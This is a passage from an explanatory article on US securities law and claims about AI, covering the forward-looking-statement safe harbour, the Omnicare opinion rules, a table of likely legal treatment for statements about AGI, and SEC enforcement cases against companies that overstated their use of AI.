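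A more specific forecast can have a different protection, the safe harbour Congress created in 1995 for forward-looking statements (forecasts, plans and goals). It shields a listed company from private lawsuits if the company labels a forecast as such and adds meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Without those warnings, investors have to prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false. Several appeals courts, including the one in the Cutera case, treat these as separate defences, so adequate warnings can protect a company whatever its executives privately believed.

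The safe harbour doesn't cover initial public offerings, when investors have no trading history to consult and sellers usually know far more than they do. It also doesn't cover companies that don't yet file regular public reports, so it protected Nvidia in 2026 but not OpenAI. It applies only to private lawsuits, so the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, can still act against a dishonest forecast.

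In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court set out separate rules for opinions. Investors can sue over an opinion in a prospectus if the speaker doesn't really hold it, or if leaving out facts about its basis makes it misleading. The table applies these rules to some possible statements about AI. The results are likely rather than certain because courts consider context.

| Statement | Likely treatment |
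|---|---|
| "AGI is coming very soon" | Puffery |
| "We expect AGI by 2029", from a listed company, with specific warnings | Safe from private lawsuits |
| The same forecast in the prospectus for a first share offering | No safe harbour, though courts may still take specific warnings into account |
| "I believe we have reached AGI", in a prospectus | Risky if the speaker doesn't believe it or hides facts that undermine it |
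| "Our AI does this without human help", when people do most of it | Fraud, if the speaker knew and investors relied on it |

The SEC's cases against AI washing have concentrated on statements like the last one. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had claimed to use AI in ways they did not. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation had misled investors by saying its drive-through ordering system removed the need for human order-takers, although most orders still needed human help. Three months later the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, alleging that he had raised more than $42 million by saying that AI completed customers' purchases when workers in the Philippines and elsewhere completed them by hand.

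Investigators could compare each of these claims with what the company was doing at the time. Nobody can do that with a forecast of AGI by 2030, and if the forecast proves wrong, that alone will not be evidence of fraud. A prosecutor would need something like an email in which the speaker admitted not believing the forecast.

Leaving AGI undefined also protects claims about the present. In a single post, Jensen Huang announced that AGI had arrived and gave a count of the processors behind GPT-6 Astra. If the count were badly wrong, investors could show it from sales records, but to show that AGI had not arrived, they would first have to persuade a court to choose a definition.

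The law on puffery assumes that investors ignore vague promotional claims, but the dot-com name changes suggest that investors sometimes respond to a new name alone. An executive who wanted investors to trust his date for AGI could put it in a prospectus with a definition that a court could apply, but his lawyers would advise against it even if he were sincere.
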